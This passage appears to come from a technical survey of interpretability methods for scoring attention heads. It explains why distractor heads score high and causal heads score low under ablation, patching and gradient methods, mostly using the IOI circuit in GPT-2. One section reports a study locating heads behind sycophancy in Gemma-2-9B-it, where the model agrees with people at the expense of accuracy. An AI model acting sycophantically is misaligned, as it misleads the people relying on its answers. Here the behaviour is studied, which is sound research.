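Memorisation doesn't affect a score that a program computes from a model's activations, but it does affect any test in which a language model chooses, groups or explains the heads. A list as widely discussed as this one is therefore a poor test of such a system. An agent can also be marked wrong for a correct answer if the published label is wrong. An earlier paper had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support the label. Haklay and colleagues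 checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

### When several standards agree

Researchers still use the IOI list. *S^3martCirc* (2026) treats recovering the listed heads as a desirable property of a search method. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* defends the practice, despite its own findings about patching. Wang and colleagues found the circuit by hand, worked out what each class of heads does, and disabled heads both individually and in groups. Few other circuits in a realistic language model have been studied this closely.

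Later methods also found many of the heads on the list. Conmy and colleagues reported an ACDC circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 listed. Nine heads chosen at random would include fewer than two of the 26 on average. The six patching set-ups in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* selected nine distinct heads in total, all of which are also on the list.

Two other studies looked at what the heads do. *InversionView* (2024) finds inputs that produce nearly the same activation in a head and examines what they have in common. Like Wang and colleagues, it found both the repeated name and its position in the S-inhibition heads' outputs. Haklay and colleagues tested the published classes by swapping the weights of pairs of heads, assuming that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. The published classes scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28 on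 a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the groups fit.

Most of these checks used similar sentences in the same model, so they are only partly independent. They are also much stronger evidence for including the heads on the list than for leaving out the others. A high rank for an established head is therefore good evidence that the score detects something real, but a high rank for 8.3 is only weak evidence of an error, and someone has to test that head itself.

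Models with built-in circuits remove part of this uncertainty because their designers know what every component is for, but which components count as necessary still depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model that computes what share of the preceding letters are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection is necessary under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but makes no difference under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy.

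Conmy and colleagues included the connection in the correct answer, but tested search methods that use or approximate resample ablation. Miller and colleagues changed the correct answer to match resample ablation and made every method score connections directly. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. InterpBench's trained circuits are also guaranteed only for certain interventions.

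Built-in circuits can also be too simple. In 99 of 129 Tracr models, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found practically no difference between the effects of noising and denoising any component. In GPT-2 small, with prompts about three unrelated names, the rank correlation between the two effects was only 0.51. A method can therefore score perfectly on most Tracr models without being tested on the interactions that make heads hard to rank in a trained model.

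## Why do distractor heads score as well as causal ones?

A head outside the list of known heads, such as 8.3, may rank high because the list is incomplete. Or it may be a distractor, which scores as high as the known heads without doing the task's specific computation. Distractors score high for different reasons, and each reason affects some metrics more than others.

| Reason for the high score | Scores most affected |
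|---|---|
| The head does general work that every task needs | Ablation effects, gradient estimates, causal gates |
| The head responds to the computation without driving it | Attention scores, probes, counts of a head's connections |
| Removing the head gives later components values they never normally receive | Zero ablation, added noise |
| The two prompts differ in more than the task variable | Activation patching and its gradient estimates |
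| The head's effect is tiny but always has the same sign | Consistency rate by direction |

### Heads that every task needs

The model needs some heads whatever the task is. Suppose a head in the first layer helps build a usable representation of each word. Removing it lowers the logit difference on IOI, but also lowers accuracy on arithmetic. The head is in that sense a cause of the IOI behaviour, but it is a distractor because it doesn't explain how the model chooses "Mary" over "John". An ablation score can't show this because it measures harm on only one task.

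The copying experiment in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* probably found heads of this kind. Four of its five selected heads are in the first two layers of the model, so their output is available to every later component. On average, removing a selected head raised the model's error on copying by 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability), compared with 0.029 for random heads. But removing the selected heads also raised the error on an arithmetic task by about 0.27 nats. The difference between the two tasks, 0.139 nats, is within the range for the middle 90% of random sets (−0.130 to 0.163). The selected heads matter for copying, but they aren't clearly more specific to it than heads chosen at random.

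Li and Subramani made the same comparison across the six tasks for which they had built consensus circuits. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ when they zero the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$ compares its own circuit with those of the other tasks in the set $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

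If zeroing the IOI circuit lowers performance on IOI by 60 percentage points, and zeroing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points. A gap near zero means that zeroing any task's circuit would have done about the same damage.

| Model | Gap under EAP-IG, in points | Gap under relevance patching, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 |
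| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 |

For circuits of single MLP neurons, the average gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points, so the tasks do differ in what they need at a finer scale. Replacing outputs with means instead of zeros changed the averages for heads and MLP blocks only slightly, to 1.6 and 6.9. The average of 5.4 for relevance patching is misleading because it comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models.

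The circuits had little specificity partly because they shared most of their components. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, which means that two circuits of 23 components share 16 or 17 of them.

These results are weaker evidence about heads than they appear, because the circuits also contained many MLP blocks. In the Gemma models, an EAP-IG circuit contained about 22 of the 26 MLP blocks. Removing that many blocks would probably make a model fail at everything, so the gap would be near zero even if the few heads in each circuit were perfectly specific. Relevance patching circuits for the same models contained more heads, and their gap was 13 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, heads made up more than half of each EAP-IG circuit, but the circuits also included more than half of the MLP blocks.

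Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into shared components and components found in only one of the two. The shared components were mostly MLP blocks, while heads tended to appear in only one circuit. Removing the components exclusive to one task's circuit usually hurt performance on the other tasks at least as much as on that task. The exception was addition, where removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. A head may therefore not be specific to a task even if it appears only in that task's circuit.

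In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and only three were among the model's 672 heads. Li and Subramani measured where these heads attend from the last position, using 16 prompts per task.

| Head | Attention to the first token | Attention to the body of the prompt | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.10 | 76% | 10% | Mostly ignores the content |
| 9.21 | 42% | 39% | Favours answer labels in multiple-choice questions |
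| 15.18 | 14% | 74% | Favours the digits, truth values or names that the task concerns |

Head 4.10 is an attention sink, meaning it puts most of its attention on the first token whatever the text contains. Xu found that in Pythia models of about 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at least 70% of heads counted as first-token heads at the standard threshold. If a researcher labels and ranks heads by their strongest pattern, first-token heads rank above heads with a weaker but relevant pattern. Xu therefore screens for the relevant pattern separately, regardless of what else a head does.

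Head 15.18 is a less clear case. It gives 47% of its attention to the names in IOI, which the model has to read to do the task, and 34% to the digits in addition. It may perform an operation that all six tasks use, finding the items that matter. Li and Subramani point to earlier work in which IOI and a question about coloured objects shared 78% of their heads in GPT-2 medium. The overlap was interpreted as a sign of a shared algorithm, but it would look the same if the heads were necessary for every task. A general-purpose head can therefore be part of a correct explanation, as long as the researcher doesn't describe it as specific to IOI.

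### Bystanders

Li and Subramani infer the roles of those three heads from attention alone. Attention can also make a head look important when nothing depends on it. A head computes its query from the residual stream, so once earlier layers have written information there, any later head whose query responds to that information will attend to different positions. The effect on the answer depends on what the head then writes and whether a later component uses it. A bystander is a head whose activity results from the computation but does not contribute to it.

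In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure and asked it to respond as one of several characters. One was balanced and honest, while three others tended to agree with people to keep harmony, win approval or avoid conflict. For each of the 96 heads in six of the model's layers, they compared the head's attention under the agreeable characters with its attention under the honest one.

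Head 26.12 had the largest shift in attention under all three agreeable characters, but removing it barely changed the model's output. Jain and colleagues conclude that the residual stream already contained the character by layer 26, and that this caused the shift in attention. Two other heads, 30.13 and 30.15, had looked like they might cause the model to avoid conflict and try to win approval. Zeroing either one changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of less than 0.00025, where zero means the predictions are identical.

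Ranking heads by attention score would have put head 26.12 first, and more prompts would only have made that ranking more certain. A consistency rate based on attention would have the same problem, because the head's attention could shift on every prompt without affecting any answer.

Head 26.12 could still help cause the behaviour, even though removing it has little effect. When Jain and colleagues zeroed six of the most important heads together, the effect for the harmony-seeking character was only 18% of the sum of the separate effects. This suggests that heads in this model can replace one another, so other heads may compensate when 26.12 is removed.

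The type of intervention can also change the verdict. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data.

According to this 2026 paper, of the heads numbered 2 in each layer, the one in layer 6 attended most narrowly, and patching it had one of the largest effects in that group. But ablating head 2 in layer 0 had about five times the effect of ablating any other head in any layer. A researcher who used only ablation might therefore dismiss the layer 6 head as a bystander, despite the patching result.

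Distractor heads can also score well on metrics based on what a researcher can decode from a head. *COMPASS* (2026) examines a method that selects the heads whose outputs best predict whether the model will answer correctly, then pushes those outputs in the direction associated with correct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, this lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 40.8% to 23.6% and that of Qwen3-4B from 53.8% to 30.6%. The paper gives this as evidence that decodable heads can have no causal effect, or the opposite of the intended one. The large drops support only the second possibility, because pushing the heads clearly changed the answers. Selecting heads instead by how far the push moved the next token's logits in the intended direction improved accuracy.

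The weights a model gives its own earlier outputs can be misleading in the same way. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studies a design in which each layer learns how much to read from different earlier parts of the network. In the MLP layers, the current block received 60% of the weight, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.25. The original token vectors received less than half as much weight, but removing them lowered it by 6.38. Another source received 8.5% to 9.9% of the weight and had almost no effect. These weights apply to whole layers rather than heads, but the results show that a source's weight can be a poor measure of its importance.

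### How often a routing score picks influential heads

Sheng and Fu measured how often a score of this type agrees with interventions. Their routing score counts the connections that an extracted circuit assigns to each head. They tested two versions of their model for predicting proof steps, each with 1,024 heads, and selected the ten heads with the highest routing scores for each of nine tasks. This gave 90 selections per model, though the same head could be selected for several tasks. They then intervened on every head separately and counted how many selections were among the 100 heads with the largest effects on the task they were selected for.

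| Intervention | Ordinary model | Model with 75% of its weights at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 31 of 90 | 46 of 90 |
| Patching from another prompt | 32 of 90 | 39 of 90 |
| Expected from random heads | 8.79 of 90 | 8.79 of 90 |

By chance, about 8.8 of the 90 selections would fall in the top 100 heads ($90 \times 100/1024$). The routing score did 3.5 to 5.2 times better, so it does carry information about which heads matter. But 44 to 59 of its 90 selections fell outside the top 100, which is roughly the top tenth of the model's heads.

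Part of the advantage over chance may arise because the selected heads were concentrated in a few layers, while the chance figure assumes a random draw from the whole model. If all the selected heads came from two layers that contained 40 of the 100 most influential heads, a random draw from those layers would give about 14 matches instead of 8.79.

A selected head outside the top 100 can still contribute to the behaviour as part of a group, even if it doesn't have a large effect alone. Many heads also had equal routing scores, so the tie-breaking rule made some selections arbitrary.

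Because of such mismatches, *ObserverBench* (2026) uses attention only to make a shortlist. It ranks 784 heads by how much more they attend to a target value than to distracting ones, ablates the top 32, and keeps eight. Some of the other 24 may also contribute to the behaviour, since the procedure keeps at most two heads per layer.

Researchers can misidentify a head's role even when its effect is real. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes heads that pass the first three tests named in its title but fail the fourth, transferability.

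### Damage from unnatural values

Ablation can give an irrelevant head a high score, because zeroing the head can disrupt later components that the task depends on. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits found with zero ablation needed more components to perform well than circuits found with mean ablation.

Suppose a name mover's attention weight on "Mary" is $\sigma(s)$, with $s = 5$, and that full attention contributes 4 logits. An earlier head writes the same vector on every prompt, and this vector adds 3 of the 5 units of $s$. Zeroing the earlier head lowers $s$ to 2 and the attention weight from 0.993 to 0.881, which reduces the name mover's contribution by 0.45 logits. The reduction is the same on every prompt, so the earlier head also has a perfect consistency rate. Yet it carries no information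 about either name, and mean ablation would give it a score of zero.

Miller and colleagues note that adding random noise to the token vectors can also take a model far from its normal range. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in networks that classify small images, replacing a unit's output with zero did significantly less damage than replacing it with its mean. This may be because units in such networks often output exactly zero, so the layers that follow regularly receive that value. Attention heads have no such tendency to output zero.

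Li and Janson argue that "out of distribution" is too imprecise a description of this problem. The prompt almost completely determines every component's output, so replacing one output while keeping the others usually creates a combination that no prompt could produce. They instead distinguish deletion from spoofing by what the replacement does to later components. They mention that training the model to treat a certain value as a sign that a component is switched off could avoid spoofing, but this has to happen before anyone studies the model.

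A head is therefore suspect if zeroing it does much more damage than replacing it with its mean. A high ratio between these two amounts means that the average can largely substitute for the head, but Jain and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the average can't, and use the ratio as a measure of specificity. For head 22.10, the ratio was 10.8 under the harmony-seeking character, so replacing the head with its average did less than a tenth of the damage that zeroing did. We would see the same result if the head's contribution were nearly constant. The same doubt applies to head 30.7, which Jain and colleagues call the most sycophancy-specific head they found, and which had a ratio between 13 and 23.

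### Prompt pairs that differ in too many ways

Patching avoids some of this damage by using values from a real prompt, but it credits a head for any difference between the two prompts that affects the answer. Suppose the change in a head's output has one part due to the task variable and another due to everything else that differs. To a first approximation, the effect of patching is

$$E(h) \approx \nabla y \cdot \delta_{\text{task}} + \nabla y \cdot \delta_{\text{other}}$$

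The score is the sum of the two terms, so a head with a large second term and no first term can rank as high as a name mover. Attribution patching and EAP-IG have the same problem because they estimate the effect of the same replacement. Adding prompts doesn't help if every pair has the same extra difference, because the head will score highly on all of them.

Sheng and Fu point out that in IOI, swapping the two names and changing the sentence template can make different heads appear necessary, and that the model's behaviour alone can't show whether the difference comes from the mechanism or the choice of prompt.

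The pairs in Li and Subramani's experiments also differ in several ways. For addition, they paired each problem with another chosen at random, so "47 + 63" might be paired with "25 + 31". Both digits of both numbers change, along with the answer and whether the sum involves a carry. A head that only moves the tens digit of the first number can get a high score, and so can a head that helps compute the carry.

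In the three sets of multiple-choice questions, the corrupted prompt reorders the same answers. Patching can then detect heads that track the right answer's letter, but it is poorly suited to detecting heads that recall the science needed to choose that answer. Using the same kind of change in all three tasks may also be one reason their circuits overlap. Head 9.21, which favours answer labels, would fit this explanation.

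Vocabulary can cause the same confusion. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) first selects heads whose removal hurts retrieval more than it hurts three matched comparison tasks. It then trains a simple classifier on each head's output and tests it on text that contains the relevant vocabulary but not the information itself. If the classifier often responds to such text, the study rejects the head despite its larger effect on retrieval, because the head may detect only the words.

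### Small effects that always have the same sign

A consistency rate by direction can't distinguish a tiny effect from a large one, as the example of heads A and D showed. This is true at any size. Let $e_i$ be the number of logits that a head adds to the logit difference on prompt $i$, and suppose that every $e_i$ is positive. The head's consistency rate is then 100%, and its mean effect is

$$\bar e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i > 0$$

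Now choose any positive number $m$, however small, and multiply every effect by $m/\bar e$:

$$e_i' = \frac{m}{\bar e}\, e_i, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i' = m, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{e_i' > 0\} = 1$$

The multiplier is positive, so no effect changes sign and the rate is still 100%, but the mean effect is now $m$. A perfect consistency rate is therefore compatible with any positive mean effect. For a head that writes straight to the output, a researcher could produce these effects by multiplying its output matrix $W_O$ by $m/\bar e$, as long as the model's final rescaling stays fixed.

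The same holds for rates below 100%. If a head's effects follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, its consistency rate is $\Phi(\mu/s)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The rate therefore depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. A head with a mean of 2 logits and a standard deviation of 0.97 passes on 98% of prompts, and so does a head with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.024.

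Tiny effects with a constant sign can arise even in heads that carry no information about the task. The model divides the final residual stream by a factor $c$ before computing the logits, so the logit difference is $y = x \cdot d / c$, where $x$ is the final vector and $d$ is the direction that separates the two names. Imagine a head that writes nothing along $d$ and that no later component reads, but whose output partly cancels the rest of the stream. Zeroing it leaves $x \cdot d$ unchanged and raises the factor to $c'$, so the logit difference changes by

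$$y' - y = y\left(\frac{c}{c'} - 1\right)$$

If the factor rises by 1% on every prompt, an average logit difference of 3.56 falls by about 0.035. The logit difference falls on every prompt where the model prefers the right name, which was 99.3% of prompts in Wang and colleagues' IOI data. The head would therefore have a consistency rate of 99.3% on IOI without distinguishing "Mary" from "John", and a high rate on any other task that the model does well.

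Testing for statistical significance doesn't solve the problem. If a head's effects were equally likely to be positive or negative, it would pass on 20 independent prompts in a row about once in a million tries. A perfect rate on 100 prompts is therefore overwhelming evidence that the head usually pushes in one direction, but it doesn't measure how strongly the head pushes.

A high consistency rate is therefore not enough reason to put a head in a circuit. The researcher also needs a minimum effect size, preferably chosen before seeing the results. Head D's effect of 0.05 logits is 1.4% of the model's logit difference on IOI, so it would pass Wang and colleagues' 1% minimum but fail a 5% minimum.

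A small effect isn't enough reason to leave a head out, either. If their effects added up, twenty heads like D would together contribute 1.0 logit, or 28% of the model's logit difference. Before excluding such heads, a researcher can ablate them together and check whether their combined effect is still small.

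## Why do some causal heads score low?

A head that contributes to the task can score close to zero. Most scores measure the effect of changing one head and leaving the others alone, so they miss contributions that depend on what the other heads do. Averaging can also hide contributions, because opposite effects cancel.

### OR gates and AND gates

Suppose a later component reads two heads, A and B, and can add up to 4 logits to the right answer. Let $a$ and $b$ equal 1 when the heads supply the right signal and 0 when they don't. In an OR gate, one signal is enough. In an AND gate, the component needs both. In an adder, each head contributes its own share:

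$$y_{\text{OR}} = 4(a + b - ab), \qquad y_{\text{AND}} = 4ab, \qquad y_{\text{ADD}} = 2a + 2b$$

Both signals are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Noising a head sets its signal to 0 in the clean run, and denoising sets it to 1 in the corrupted run. The table gives the change in logits.

| Gate | Noise one head | Noise both | Denoise one head | Denoise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
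| OR | 0 | −4 | +4 | +4 |
| AND | −4 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Adder | −2 | −4 | +2 | +4 |

Noising one head at a time detects both heads of the AND gate but gives both heads of the OR gate a score of zero. Denoising does the reverse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most search methods rely on noising, so they tend to miss redundant heads.

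Gradients also miss the heads in the OR gate. The slope of the OR gate with respect to $a$ is $4(1-b)$, which is zero on the clean prompt because $b = 1$. Attribution patching around the clean run therefore gives both heads a score of zero. EAP-IG does better because it averages the slope over blends of the two prompts. If $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1 in five steps, each head scores 1.6 logits in the OR gate and 2.4 in the AND gate.

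A greedy search such as ACDC finds only one of the two heads in an OR gate. It removes the first head it tests, because removing that head alone changes nothing, and then has to keep the second. The order of testing determines which head ends up in the circuit.

Chen and colleagues looked for such gates among the connections GPT-2 small uses for IOI. They ran one search with noising and one with denoising, adjusted to return similar numbers of connections. They classified connections found only by noising as parts of AND gates, those found only by denoising as parts of OR gates, and those found by both as parts of adders. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing the second connection added little damage for AND gates but a lot for adders. Removing one connection of an OR gate had little effect, but this is weak evidence, since they had classified those connections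 as OR because noising had not found them.

The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads of the same class, while the inputs to an AND gate usually came from different classes. Heads that do the same job are therefore the most likely to mask one another's effects.

Real heads rarely form perfect gates, but the gap between the two patching directions shows which kind they resemble. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* calls this gap the interaction effect:

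$$\text{interaction} = \text{loss from noising} - \text{gain from denoising}$$

The interaction is −4 for each head in the OR gate, +4 in the AND gate and 0 in the adder. In GPT-2 small, it was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6. It was also negative for the backup name movers, which is why noising gives them low scores. Noising and denoising can rank heads very differently. On IOI in GPT-2 medium, the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.15.

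### Backup name movers

The name movers and their backups are the best-known case of self-repair, which lowers the scores of both groups. A name mover scores low because other heads make up for its loss, and a backup scores low because it does little while the name movers are intact. Dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, may encourage such redundancy, but researchers have also seen self-repair in models trained without dropout.

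In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads compensate for missing name movers. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

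Testing on more prompts doesn't solve the problem. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely idle backup head can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant head. No score computed from these quantities can distinguish them, because they differ only once the main heads are removed.

Their method therefore measures each head twice. Let $S$ be a set of main heads that the researcher already knows, and let $\mathcal{E}$ be the size of the change in the model's predictions when head $u$ is ablated. The score is the growth in that effect:

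$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

They took the three name movers as $S$ and checked how well several scores separated the eight published backups from the other 133 heads.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, intact model | 0.581 |
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP*, intact model | 0.665 |
| Single ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
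| Growth in the ablation effect | 0.941 |

Measuring heads only after the removal gives high scores to both backups and heads that were already important. Subtracting each head's score from before the removal filters out the heads that were already important. The average precision was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for AtP* and about 0.06 for a random order, but the top of the ranking still contains heads that are not on the published list.

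The result depends on which heads are removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, at similar depths and whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40. To test whether the selected heads carry out the repair, they also removed the name movers and held other heads at their normal outputs so that these heads could not compensate. Holding the eight published backups fixed caused a further loss of 0.57 logits, compared with 0.90 for the eight heads with the most growth. Heads outside the published list probably contribute to the repair.

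The evidence is weaker outside this example. Growth agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on other prompts and other classes of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires knowing the main heads in advance.

### How much repair is a fixed counterweight?

The word "backup" suggests a head that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the response is already present in the intact model and that ablation merely reveals it. To test this, they varied the strength of the intervention. They paired IOI prompts that differ by swapping the two names, and moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 along the line between their values on the two prompts:

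$$h(\lambda) = \frac{h + h'}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}(h - h')$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the heads have their normal output $h$, and at $\lambda = -1$ they have their output on the other prompt, $h'$. At $\lambda = 0$ they favour neither name. At each strength, the researchers measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later head $r$ by replacing its output with the one from the partner prompt. A head that switches on after a failure would contribute a constant amount until $\lambda$ fell below some level. A head that always responds in proportion would follow a straight line:

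$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the head is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens.

The intervention could reach ten of the tested heads, all in the last two layers. Seven of them responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, followed by backup head 11.2, at −0.127. If we add the seven slopes, 10.7 accounts for 71% of the response, and the four published backup heads among the seven account for 20%. On this rough count, most of the apparent repair comes from a head that suppresses the right name less, rather than from heads that start to promote it.

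Of the other three heads, 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded, and 11.10, the second negative name mover, had a curved response. Head 11.10 reads the name movers' signal largely through 10.7, the other negative name mover. When Ahmad and colleagues included 10.7 in the intervention, the curve became a straight line and the slope went from −0.07 to −0.27, which showed that 10.7 had been hiding 11.10's response.

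A head can look idle in the intact model even if its contribution changes linearly with $\lambda$, without any switch. Suppose a head has $\text{own}_r = 0.3$ and $\gamma_r = -0.3$. It contributes nothing at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.3 logits at $\lambda = 0$, so a score computed on the intact model would miss it. The two studies therefore disagree more about how to describe self-repair than about how to detect it.

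The test has limits. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at three strengths and checked it at two others in between, so they showed that the response is smooth but not that it must be straight. They could not test backup heads 9.0 and 9.7, which are in the same layer as the name movers they changed. They also say that their results do not rule out a head that really switches on.

On their scale, mean-ablating head 9.6 amounts to a different $\lambda$ for every pair of prompts, and for 40% of pairs $\lambda$ is outside the range from −1 to 1. Averaging over prompts therefore mixes weak interventions with very strong ones, which is why repair looks erratic under ordinary ablation.

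### S-inhibition heads at high sparsity

S-inhibition heads can score low for a different reason. They affect the answer by changing the name movers' queries, so their influence passes through a softmax, where gradient estimates are unreliable, as the underestimate of head 4.11 showed.

Ranking connections instead of heads makes this worse. Suppose one head affects the answer by 1.2 logits in total, through six later heads that each account for 0.2. A name mover affects it by 0.8 logits through one connection to the output. Ranking heads puts the first one above the name mover. But if a researcher ranks connections and discards those below 0.3 logits, the first head loses all six of its connections and is left out of the results.

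Gu, Nair and colleagues report this kind of loss on IOI in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025). When they used edge attribution patching (EAP) to discard about 94% of GPT-2 small's connections, the remaining circuit lacked some of the S-inhibition heads. They attribute this to the way these heads work together, which gives each one a low individual score.

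The hybrid method HAP first applies EAP with a very low threshold, so that it discards only connections that are almost certainly unimportant. A slower method, edge pruning, then makes the final selection by giving each remaining connection a mask value between 0 and 1. It adjusts all the values together by gradient descent to keep the circuit's predictions close to the full model's while reaching the target sparsity. Because edge pruning evaluates the connections in combination, a connection with a low individual score can survive if the circuit works badly without it. All four S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, remained in the final circuit.

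| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 |
| HAP | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 |

HAP's circuit is slightly worse than the one from edge pruning alone, so the first step saves time but doesn't improve the result. Gu and colleagues tested one task in one model and did not tune the first threshold.

S-inhibition heads score low under some methods but not others. EAP-IG ranked them near the top in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. The loss of these heads that Gu and colleagues found comes from combining EAP's estimates with a strict cutoff on connections.

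### Effects that cancel

A causal head can also score low because a researcher adds up effects with opposite signs, either from different prompts or from different token positions in the same prompt. In this invented example, three heads act at two positions on two prompts.

| Head | Effects on prompt 1 | Effects on prompt 2 | Signed average | Absolute value per prompt | Absolute value per position |
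|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.9, −0.8 | +0.9, −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Y | +1.0, 0 | −1.0, 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Z | +0.3, 0 | +0.3, 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The signed average ranks head Z first. Taking the absolute value on each prompt before averaging ranks Y first but still misses X, because X's effects at different positions cancel within each prompt. Detecting X requires a separate score for each position.

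Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how often this matters for connections on IOI in GPT-2 small. They ranked the connections by EAP twice, once taking absolute values before summing the scores over positions and once after. The top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.1%. Rankings by the same method from different subsets of the data differed by 3.9%, so sampling noise explains little of the gap.

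Adding up absolute values causes the opposite error. A connection with an effect of 0.1 at each of 20 positions totals 2.0 and outranks one with a single effect of 1.5. When Haklay and colleagues compared summing over positions with taking the largest value at any position, the top 1% differed by 17.5%, versus 3.6% in the control.

They therefore keep positions separate. Their method scores each connection at each position, as well as the connections that attention makes between positions through queries, keys and values. This is simple when every prompt has the same structure. When prompts differ in length, they divide the text into labelled spans, such as "subject", and compare the same span across prompts. The circuits they found this way were smaller for the same faithfulness. Effects can still cancel inside a span or between prompts, because the span score sums signed effects within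 the span, then averages them over prompts.

If X's effects add, removing the head everywhere would change the answer by about 0.1 logits, so its low signed score is accurate in that sense. The signed total is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict the effect of removing the whole head, but one who wants to know how the model reaches its answer needs the separate effects.

### Negative name movers

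Heads 10.7 and 11.10 have large effects that don't cancel, but these effects are opposite in sign to those of the name movers. Wang and colleagues repeated their name-copying check with the sign of these heads' output reversed, and the input name was among the top five tokens in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

A ranking by how much each head helps puts the negative name movers last, behind more than a hundred heads that do nothing, while a ranking by absolute effect puts them near the top. A standard evaluation may barely reflect this difference. For example, a ranking that puts the other 24 IOI heads first and the two negative name movers last still has an average precision of 0.94.

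As with the faithfulness measures, a signed ranking suits finding a small circuit that gives the right answer, and an absolute ranking suits explaining the full model. Understanding the other scores also requires the absolute ranking, because head 10.7 responds when a name mover is ablated, which makes the name mover's total effect look smaller than its direct effect.

### Cutoffs and groups

A head that falls below a fixed cutoff on one test, under one set of conditions, may still contribute to the behaviour. In the OR gate above, a cutoff of 1 logit on noising scores would exclude both heads, although removing them together causes a drop of 4 logits. Lowering the cutoff would not help, because both scores are exactly zero. Ranking the heads by denoising scores as well, and keeping those that rank high on either measure, would include them.

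To find a near-idle backup, the researcher has to remove the leading heads and score the rest again. With the three name movers as the leading heads, the growth score takes 284 evaluations, two for each of the 141 remaining heads plus two that they share. Testing every pair of heads would take far more.

Researchers can check whether single scores are enough by predicting the effect of removing a group. If heads don't interact, the effect of removing several is the sum of their individual effects. A pairwise model adds a term for every two heads removed together:

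$$\hat{Y}(m) = \beta_0 + \sum_h \beta_h m_h + \sum_{h<k} \beta_{hk}\, m_h m_k$$

Here $m_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is removed and 0 otherwise. In an OR gate, the two individual terms are zero and the pair term equals the whole effect.

*ObserverBench* tested whether such terms improve predictions. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it used the three name movers, the eight backups and the two negative name movers. It fitted several models to the effects of removing 160 combinations of these heads, then predicted the effects of 320 new combinations. The additive model had an average error of 0.486 logits. A model based on the number of heads removed from each class, with a term for each pair of classes, had an error of 0.395. Keeping only the pair term for name movers and negative name movers gave almost the same error, 0.394, which fits the large counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues found in 10.7. In Qwen2.5-7B,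 on a copying task with eight heads, terms for individual pairs of heads cut the error from 0.121 to 0.040.

Better predictions did not reliably lead to better decisions. *ObserverBench* also used each model to choose a combination whose removal would lower the logit difference by a set amount. On IOI, the class-pair model did not beat the additive models by more than chance could explain. The average effect of its chosen combinations was closer to the target, but their effects varied more from prompt to prompt. In a later test with a target of one logit, training a model to predict the average miss on individual prompts, rather than the average effect, reduced that miss by 18.5%.

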